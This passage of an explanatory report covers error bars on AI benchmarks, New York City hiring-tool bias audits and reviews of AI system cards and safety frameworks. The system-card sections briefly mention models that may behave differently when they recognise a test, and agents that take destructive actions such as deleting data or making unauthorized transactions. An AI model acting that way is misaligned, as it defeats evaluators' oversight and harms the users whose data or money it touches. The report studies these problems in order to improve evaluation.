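| 1,000 | ±3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 0.03% |

The upper bound assumes that the 100 attempts are independent. If they are ten rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the developer has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26 percent. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Attackers look for unusual requests that work, so the failure rate under attack could be far higher than any bound calculated from ordinary prompts.

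### Error bars for language-model tests

Until recently, developers usually published benchmark scores without indicating their uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, described an industry habit of printing the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have included. Each score then has a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score across repeated samples, and the 95 percent confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

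The ordinary formula for the standard error gives too small a figure when questions are related. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. For one set of results from Anthropic's models, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points. When Miller allowed for the grouping, it was 1.34 points, about three times as large. For a mathematics test with 250 problems translated into ten languages, the standard error was nearly twice what the ordinary formula gave.

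Two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so analyzing the difference question by question cancels some of the variation they share and makes the comparison more precise. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on each of two tests and Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a third, so a reader who sees only the scores would pick Dreadnought as the better model. But the third test has 5,000 questions, and Galleon's lead there is the only one of the three that chance does not easily explain, so the evidence favors Galleon.

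Miller's formulas depend on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many current tests are too small for the theorem to apply. Their examples are a mathematics contest with 15 problems, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which have fewer than three problems. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true score were certainly 100 percent. The Wilson interval, an older formula that works better in small samples, gives a range of 84 to 100 percent. A Bayesian calculation that treats all true scores as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same range.

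To see how often the usual intervals fail, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results with known true scores, on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time, a modest shortfall that was larger on smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95 percent at every size. There is little reason to keep the usual formula for a simple score, since these alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modeled the grouping was reliable throughout. Miller's correction fell short on small tests.

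The right interval also depends on what the reader wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separate two quantities a single score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds variation, so anyone who reads a safety test as a guide to real use needs the wider interval. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the two quantities for 22 leading models and notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

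*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or described language-model benchmarks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. The survey adds that many of the reported differences may still be real. The review covered mainly academic work and could miss benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, so the 16 percent figure does not describe system cards.

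### Do intervals confuse readers or protect bad results?

One objection to publishing intervals, supported by some evidence, is that ordinary readers will misunderstand them or stop trusting the figures. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups in which women saw a graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. A confidence interval confused the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information, while the better-educated groups generally wanted patients to see it.

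Larger experiments are more encouraging, because they found that giving a numerical range lowers trust only slightly, if at all. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a statistic alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the statistic alone and 4.31 with the range, a difference that chance could explain, but only 3.51 with the vague sentence. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for COVID-19 hospital care. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. A company that wants to keep readers'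 trust should therefore prefer a range to a general remark about limitations.

Apart from its effect on trust, an interval should help readers judge how uncertain a figure is. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around an unemployment figure in a second experiment, people's sense of its uncertainty hardly changed. Such readers might treat an impact ratio based on 40 women much like one based on 4,000. The experiments used familiar statistics, so they don't settle how people read AI audits, but they suggest that an interval should come with a plain statement, such as "this audit is too small to rule out a ratio of 0.7".

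Error bars on charts can still mislead readers. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the computer scientist Ian Arawjo complains that AI companies' error bars usually extend one standard error each way, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68 percent of the time, but viewers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Readers who know what the bars show can roughly double their length to get a 95 percent confidence interval.

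The other objection is that companies can use uncertainty as an excuse. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 can point to a wide interval and say that the result is not statistically significant. The federal guidelines partly support this argument. Holistic AI notes that, under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not amount to adverse impact if the sample is small. The excuse works because the usual test assumes that the tool is fair until the data show otherwise, so a company benefits from having little data.

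Singh and colleagues mention that an auditor can reverse this presumption and test whether the data show that a model is fair. An employer would then have to show that the whole interval lies above 0.8. With 200 men and 40 women, even an observed ratio of 1.0 would fail, because its interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.40. The employer would need about 465 men and 93 women to pass with that ratio. Small samples would no longer help a company with an unfair tool, but a small employer with a fair tool could not prove its fairness without pooling data with other employers. A pooled result can hide differences between those employers.

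## Studies of the bias audits employers posted in New York City

Readers can account for a small sample or a pooled result only if the employer posts its audit and the audit shows where the figures came from. Researchers who looked for audits under Local Law 144 found few, and many of those lacked basic information, such as which job the results covered. But employers did not hide every bad result, since about half of the audits disclosed at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

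### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance*, by Wright and colleagues, describes a study in late 2023 in which 155 students at Cornell University searched for bias audits from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers picked the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked every document the students had saved and asked the employers whether the search had missed anything.

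The search produced 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about an automated tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Employers may send the notice by mail or email instead, so some applicants may have received one that the students could not see. The audits were also hard to recognize among privacy policies and diversity reports. Only 31 percent of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits.

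These low counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only the one that relies on it more heavily needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said it did not apply to them.

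An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no automated hiring tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or is withholding an audit it has already paid for. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance." In Dye's model of firms that may have nothing to report, this kind of uncertainty lets companies with bad results stay silent.

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold or remove audits. Several auditors told the researchers' colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took its audit down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client not to publish. The study cannot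 show how common withholding is, and the employers it sampled, which hire Cornell graduates, may differ from warehouses or restaurants.

### What auditors told interviewers

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think the law worked well. One practical problem was that the law puts the duty on the employer, while the vendor usually has the data. Vendors worried about trade secrets, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes kept auditors from seeing what they needed.

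Auditors who did get the data had a lot of freedom in using it. One said that the city's guidance barely covers sampling and that, acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors said they would never do this, but a reader of the finished audit couldn't tell if someone had.

The interviews also revealed practices that the rules forbid. Some auditors inferred applicants' race or sex from their names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were men, because about half the US population is. A ratio calculated from this assumption does not measure how the tool treats women.

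Other interviewees described benefits that a search of websites would miss. One said the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and talk about responsible use, and several offered training or help with data management alongside the audit. These are secondhand accounts from people who sell such services. Only a minority of the 42 people the researchers invited took part, so the interviews show what can go right or wrong in an audit but not how often.

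### What the posted audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They counted the results for one tool and one position in a given year as one audit, which gave them 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organizations.

Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants. Another 16 percent used test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data, and the researchers could not identify the source in the remaining 9 percent. For some of the test data, the auditors had generated applicants' scores at random, with every value in a range equally likely. If all groups' scores come from the same random process, a large enough sample will give ratios close to 1.0 no matter how biased the tool is.

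Real data may also come from other employers, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that contained some identical figures, apparently because the auditor, DCI Consulting Group, had used the same analyses for several clients. This may well be lawful, but employers set their own cut-offs, so an applicant to an airline may be reading results that describe a drug company or a clothing store just as well.

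Auditors may omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, a rule that mostly affects Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason. The rule makes sense for small audits, where such a ratio would be mostly noise. But it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In an audit as large as Harver's comparison of 283,256 women and men, a group could have more than 5,000 members and still fall below 2 percent. A minimum group size would be a better test.

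Fifty-four percent of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the denominator is supposed to be the highest selection rate. Suppose three groups have rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The lowest group's ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, but an auditor who uses the middle group as the reference gets 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. An auditor may have a good reason to do this, since the group with the highest rate may be very small and have a high rate by chance. One auditor appears to have excluded groups under 2 percent as references. But the choice of reference can move a ratio across the 0.8 threshold, and readers who assume that every auditor follows the legal definition will compare figures that are not comparable.

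Many audits also lacked the context needed to interpret their figures. In 86 percent of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62 percent, they could not find the job. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

Older audits were often hard to find because employers and auditors had overwritten them by posting new ones at the same web address. The team found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, so they would not have needed a new audit.

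Vendors still drew sweeping conclusions. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, although the audit used only test data. BABL AI gave passes to audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on any criterion. The tools may have met its criteria, or companies may not publish failures.

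### How far missing data could move a ratio

Eighty-three percent of the audits reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. The law requires auditors to report how many such applicants there were, but not how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how much including these applicants could change each impact ratio.

Suppose an audit covers n applicants known to belong to a group, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants whose group is unknown. In the extreme case, all x belong to this group. If the tool selected none of them, the group's selection rate is as low as it can be, and if it selected all of them, the rate is as high as it can be:

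s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

For example, a tool might select 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, while 50 other applicants' group membership is unknown and the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5. The published ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 40 / 150 = 0.27, if all 50 belong to the group and none were selected, to 90 / 150 = 0.60, if all 50 belong to it and all were selected. Its ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. At the upper end, the group would have the highest selection rate, so its ratio under the legal definition would be 1.0.

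The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the researchers also assumed that they have the same demographic mix as the known ones. If the group makes up half of the known applicants in the example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would belong to it. Its selection rate would then be between 40 / 125 = 0.32 and 65 / 125 = 0.52, and its ratio between 0.64 and 1.04.

Under the extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants had a lower limit below 0.8. If the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share is 28 percent. Gerchick and colleagues also doubt the second assumption, because research on how employers collect demographic data suggests that people who skip demographic questions differ from those who answer them.

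Both figures describe the worst case, in which the tool rejected every unknown applicant assigned to the group, so they don't estimate how many tools would fail the four-fifths rule with complete data. They also include ratios that were already below 0.8 when the employer published them. Still, the calculation shows that many ratios above 0.8 are weak evidence of fairness. For the smallest groups, even a little missing data means the ratio could be almost anything.

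Companies could narrow these ranges without asking applicants anything more, because they already know which of the unknown applicants advanced. Suppose 20 of the 50 did. The group's selection rate is lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the 20 who advanced do, which gives 40 / 130 = 0.31. The rate is highest if all 20 who advanced belong to the group and none of the 30 rejected do, which gives 60 / 120 = 0.50. With the comparison rate still at 0.5, the ratio must be between 0.62 and 1.0. This range is still wide, but it is more than 40 percent narrower than before.

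### The low ratios that employers did publish

Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* seems to contradict this, reporting that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. It also puts the share above 0.8 at 96 percent, although having nine of 386 below would leave about 98 percent.

Much of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. An audit that reports two sexes, seven race and ethnicity categories and their 14 combinations has 23 ratios, or about 18 if the auditor omits a fifth of them. If each of the 18 had an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one would be is 1 − 0.96¹⁸, or 52 percent. If each had a 2.3 percent chance, or nine in 386, it would be 34 percent. Real ratios within an audit are not independent, but the example shows that most ratios can be above 0.8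 while a large share of audits contain at least one below it.

The samples also differ. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports from the law's first months, while Gerchick and colleagues had 44 from a longer period. The larger collection includes the duplicated HireVue results, so some low ratios may be counted more than once, and the 53 percent figure is a share of audits rather than tools.

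A low ratio also does not prove that a tool is biased. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, which involve smaller groups, where chance has more effect. The researchers found a ratio below 0.8 in 23 percent of the individual sets of comparisons. In 41 percent of those sets, a group of non-white applicants had a selection rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, as would be expected if chance produced many of them.

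The low ratios in the published audits are evidence that employers do not post only flattering results. Without the law, vendors would have had little reason to publish them. But the employers that posted an audit may have had better results than those that did not, so selective reporting is still possible.

There is less evidence that low ratios had consequences. Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers they could not tell whether a ratio changed because the vendor altered the tool or because the data differed. As of 2025 they knew of no enforcement action under the law. None of the three studies documents a vendor improving a tool in response to a published ratio.

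One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York City jobs to comply with the law. This change might not help applicants. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so applicants cannot tell whether the recruiters are fairer than the tools they replaced.

### The State Comptroller's audit and what the city has done since

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP, the city department responsible for Local Law 144, enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools, Hoodline (2026) reported.

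The Comptroller's staff found one likely reason when they called the city's 311 hotline to complain about such tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the audits behind a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

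The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The department might have cleared some of these after an investigation, but the gap between one and 17 suggests that it had not looked closely. DLA Piper notes that the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

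All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could find flaws in audits but not employers that had failed to post one. In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak evidence of compliance, because a department that receives two complaints and reviews only companies that have posted audits would see little non-compliance even if it were common.

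The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

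Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the mayor has also given more money and staff to the department, which has a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). The City Council is considering a bill to create an AI oversight office that would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement actions, Hoodline reported.

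These changes address the resource problem that the department cited in 2025. Whether they improve the published audits will depend on how much attention the department gives hiring tools, because it is also pursuing personalized pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### Proposed repairs

All three studies recommend that employers submit their audits to a central public archive. Under Gerchick and colleagues' proposal, the enforcing agency would keep every audit online, and employers would have to register an audit before using a tool. Each new audit would have its own web address, so employers could not overwrite the old ones. Job seekers could compare employers in one place, and researchers would not need hundreds of hours to collect the documents.

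An archive would not end null compliance, since an employer that considers its tool exempt would file nothing. Wright and colleagues would therefore extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants from their data, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also require results for the human alternative. Groves and colleagues suggest placing duties on vendors as well, and one of their interviewees wanted vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. A city has limited power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or federal law would be a better way to impose duties on them.

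The archive would be more useful if the audits contained more information. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format that computers can read, and results for more groups, including people with disabilities and older applicants. They also recommend nine fields that each audit should include.

| Proposed field | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Tool identifier and version | Readers cannot tell whether a tool changed between audits |
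| Date of first use | 86% of audits lack it |
| Period the data cover | Some new audits appear to reuse an earlier period |
| How the auditor collected, combined and filtered the data | Pooled and duplicated results look like the employer's own |
| Results for applicants of unknown race or sex | The law requires only a count |
| Range allowing for missing data | A published 0.8 could be 0.53 |
| Disparities across the whole range of scores | The median may be far from the employer's cut-off |
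| A conclusion that follows published guidelines | Auditors and vendors define their own passes |
| Who reviewed the results and how the company acts on them | Readers cannot see any response to a low ratio |

The list does not include a confidence interval for sampling error, which would be easy to add.

Employers have objected to the cost of the law since the city drafted it. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients often began by asking whether an audit was a good use of resources, and vendors lobbied for narrower definitions and more control over the process. Of the proposed fields, a version number, a date and the selection rate of unknown applicants cost almost nothing to add once an auditor has the data. Checking disparities at every cut-off takes more work, and a vendor may consider some details of its scoring to be trade secrets.

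Better reporting could also lead fewer employers to publish audits. A searchable archive would make low ratios easier for plaintiffs' lawyers to find, which would give employers another reason to declare their tools exempt. *Null Compliance* raises the possibility of a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability for what they disclose. More employers might then publish, but applicants could lose the ability to use the audits as evidence in court, which some auditors see as one of the law's main benefits.

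Privacy is a harder problem, because the most direct way to fix missing data is to ask more applicants for their race and sex. Some have good reason to refuse. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that statements welcoming diversity encouraged minority applicants to reveal their background, which then exposed them to discrimination. Employers can reduce this risk by keeping the answers away from recruiters. The published tables can also reveal individual results when groups are very small. If an audit lists one Pacific Islander woman and a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows she applied can tell that the tool rejected her. An archive could combine such groups or withhold their figures, but those applicants would then learn even less about how the tool treats people like them.

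## Reviews of system cards and transparency reports

In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model and explains why the risk is low enough to release it, whereas an employer that publishes a New York bias audit leaves readers to interpret the ratios. Reviewers of system cards and the safety frameworks behind them have found vague thresholds, missing test settings and commitments that developers weakened without announcing the change. But developers have also published results that reflect badly on their models, and a watchdog group has used OpenAI's documents to accuse it of breaking California's law.

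### From a test result to the decision to release

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it had to judge whether the model could help someone make a new chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, explains the threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialized expertise that such a weapon requires. Anthropic ran automated tests and tests run by people, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise.

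To check this conclusion, readers need to know what the tasks were, how many attempts or participants there were, and what Anthropic compared the results with. They also need to know which result would have crossed the threshold and why the tasks are a fair substitute for making a weapon. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026. A model could do well on that task and still be of little use to an attacker, or do badly on it and still help with another step. Someone has to judge how the task relates to the danger, and MCNAIR notes how much the assessment depends on labor-intensive evaluations.

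Evaluations that compare people working with and without a model are expensive, so they tend to be small. Suppose ten teams plan a laboratory project with a model's help and ten without it, and experts score the plans out of 100. The teams with the model average 60, the others average 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 15. The developer's threshold is a gain of 20 points. The standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 6.7 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to 24. The model may therefore be no help at all or may exceed the threshold, even though the observed gain of 10 points looks safe.

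The developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant gain, although its trial was too small to rule out a dangerous gain. If the true gain were 25 points, a trial of this size would show a gain below 20 points about 23 percent of the time. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 70 teams in each group.

Most real thresholds are descriptions without numbers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two conditions for the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Words such as "many" leave OpenAI room for judgment.

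OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical but still released it in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that the rating triggered new internal safeguards and a phased release that began with trusted users. The case for releasing Astra therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, so readers need test results for the safeguards as well as for the model.

### When the evidence is a comparison with another model

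Developers can also argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, because it is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as very low.

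Relying on a stronger model's results to rate a weaker one is reasonable for dangerous skills. If the stronger model can't do something, the weaker one probably can't either, provided that the tests cover the relevant skill. But any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the company's "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. A reader of the earlier Opus 5 card would want to know whether that uncertainty extends to the ratings that card relied on. The argument is weaker for conduct, because a less capable model is not necessarily better behaved.

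OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is "significantly less likely" than the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions or deleting data. That is a reason to prefer Astra to Sol, but a customer can't learn from it how often Astra deletes data. If an agent's failure rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, its developer could announce that the rate had halved, but the agent would still fail about ten times in 1,000 tasks.

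### Which version, which tests, which pages

Readers may assume that a system card's results describe the model they can use. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable and Mythos are the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers (filters that check for dangerous use). Tests without the filters measure what someone could do after getting past them, while tests with the filters measure what an ordinary user could do. Both are useful, but a reader who confuses them will worry too much or too little.

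Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list model versions other than the released one that outside evaluators have tested, including snapshots saved before release, variants without the usual safeguards, and models that developers use only internally. Testing a variant without safeguards can be the best way to find out what a model can do. Results from an early snapshot can make the finished model look less capable than it is. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

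A system card can also change after publication. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company updated some of its alignment tests after the release and added results on the new versions to an appendix on September 22. Anthropic used the change log of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to correct a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. The company had written that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training questions, but it had also used the public test questions. The published scores came from a separate set of questions that it had not used for training. Without the log, readers could not have told that the original statement was wrong.

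People outside the company can't tell how many tests a system card leaves out. As Goodwin explains, California requires developers to report the assessments they conduct as part of their safety frameworks. This requirement may not cover exploratory tests, in which case a developer could run several tests and make the most flattering one its official assessment.

Redaction creates a similar problem, because a reader can't tell whether the missing passages would change her mind. In the card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic links to a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report. Some redaction is justified, since a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators state whether any redaction in their reports is material to the conclusions. Developers could have an outsider do the same for their own cards.

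The cards are also very long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its reviewer skipped parts of a 319-page card. Grossman feared this flood of disclosure, which is a problem even for regular readers of these documents.

### Test settings missing from the public record

A language model's score depends on the wording of the question, the length of answer allowed, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked whether such details were available for about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

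The gap was widest for results that developers reported. Where developers and outsiders had reported the same results, the developers' records contained none of the settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 percent of them. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with.

Reuel and colleagues took their data from existing collections, so a developer may have published some of the missing settings somewhere the collections did not cover. Because most of the results are ordinary benchmark scores, the 96.5 percent is not an estimate of the share of catastrophic-risk tests that lack these details.

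### Safety frameworks that are vague or change quietly

A system card can show that a model stayed below a threshold only if the developer defined the threshold clearly in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

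All 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any developer breaking its own rules. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure written promises, so a careful developer with a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the standard is demanding for a young industry. But a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting practices that at least one competitor already follows.

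Developers also revise their frameworks, so a model that meets the current version might have failed an earlier one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published an account of the changes, such as a change log or an announcement. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each material change, such as a change in a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was.

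The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them, mentioned 134 only in general terms and left out 118. Zhu counts the last two groups, 64 percent of the changes, as undisclosed. The changes left out entirely make up 30 percent.

| Revision | Material changes | Clearly identified | Mentioned in general terms | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
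| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI research as progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to giving outside researchers and governments continued access. It made this discretionary and did not mention the change in its list of 12 changes.

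Across all 12 revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to 48 percent. Developers were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. By Zhu's broader count, they did not disclose the change for 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

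The study's main weakness is that Zhu wrote the rules for classifying the changes and no other person applied them independently. Zhu used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for the first round and most of the checks, and two other Claude models to check a sample of 50 commitments. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account identified a change clearly or only in general terms, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. The 64 percent figure also depends on how finely one divides the documents, and falls to 49 percent if each section counts as one unit.

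SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The undisclosed share was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement. A developer can justify a revision without listing what changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest one. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

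Zhu also cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring scorecard of what developers disclose about their models. Scores improved at first and then declined. Fewer disclosures and looser frameworks make a good system card harder to interpret, even if every result in it is accurate.

### California's law in its first year

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They say the state also has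 to choose how detailed the safety frameworks should be.

The report's contributors know these institutions well. One writer has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports. A member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

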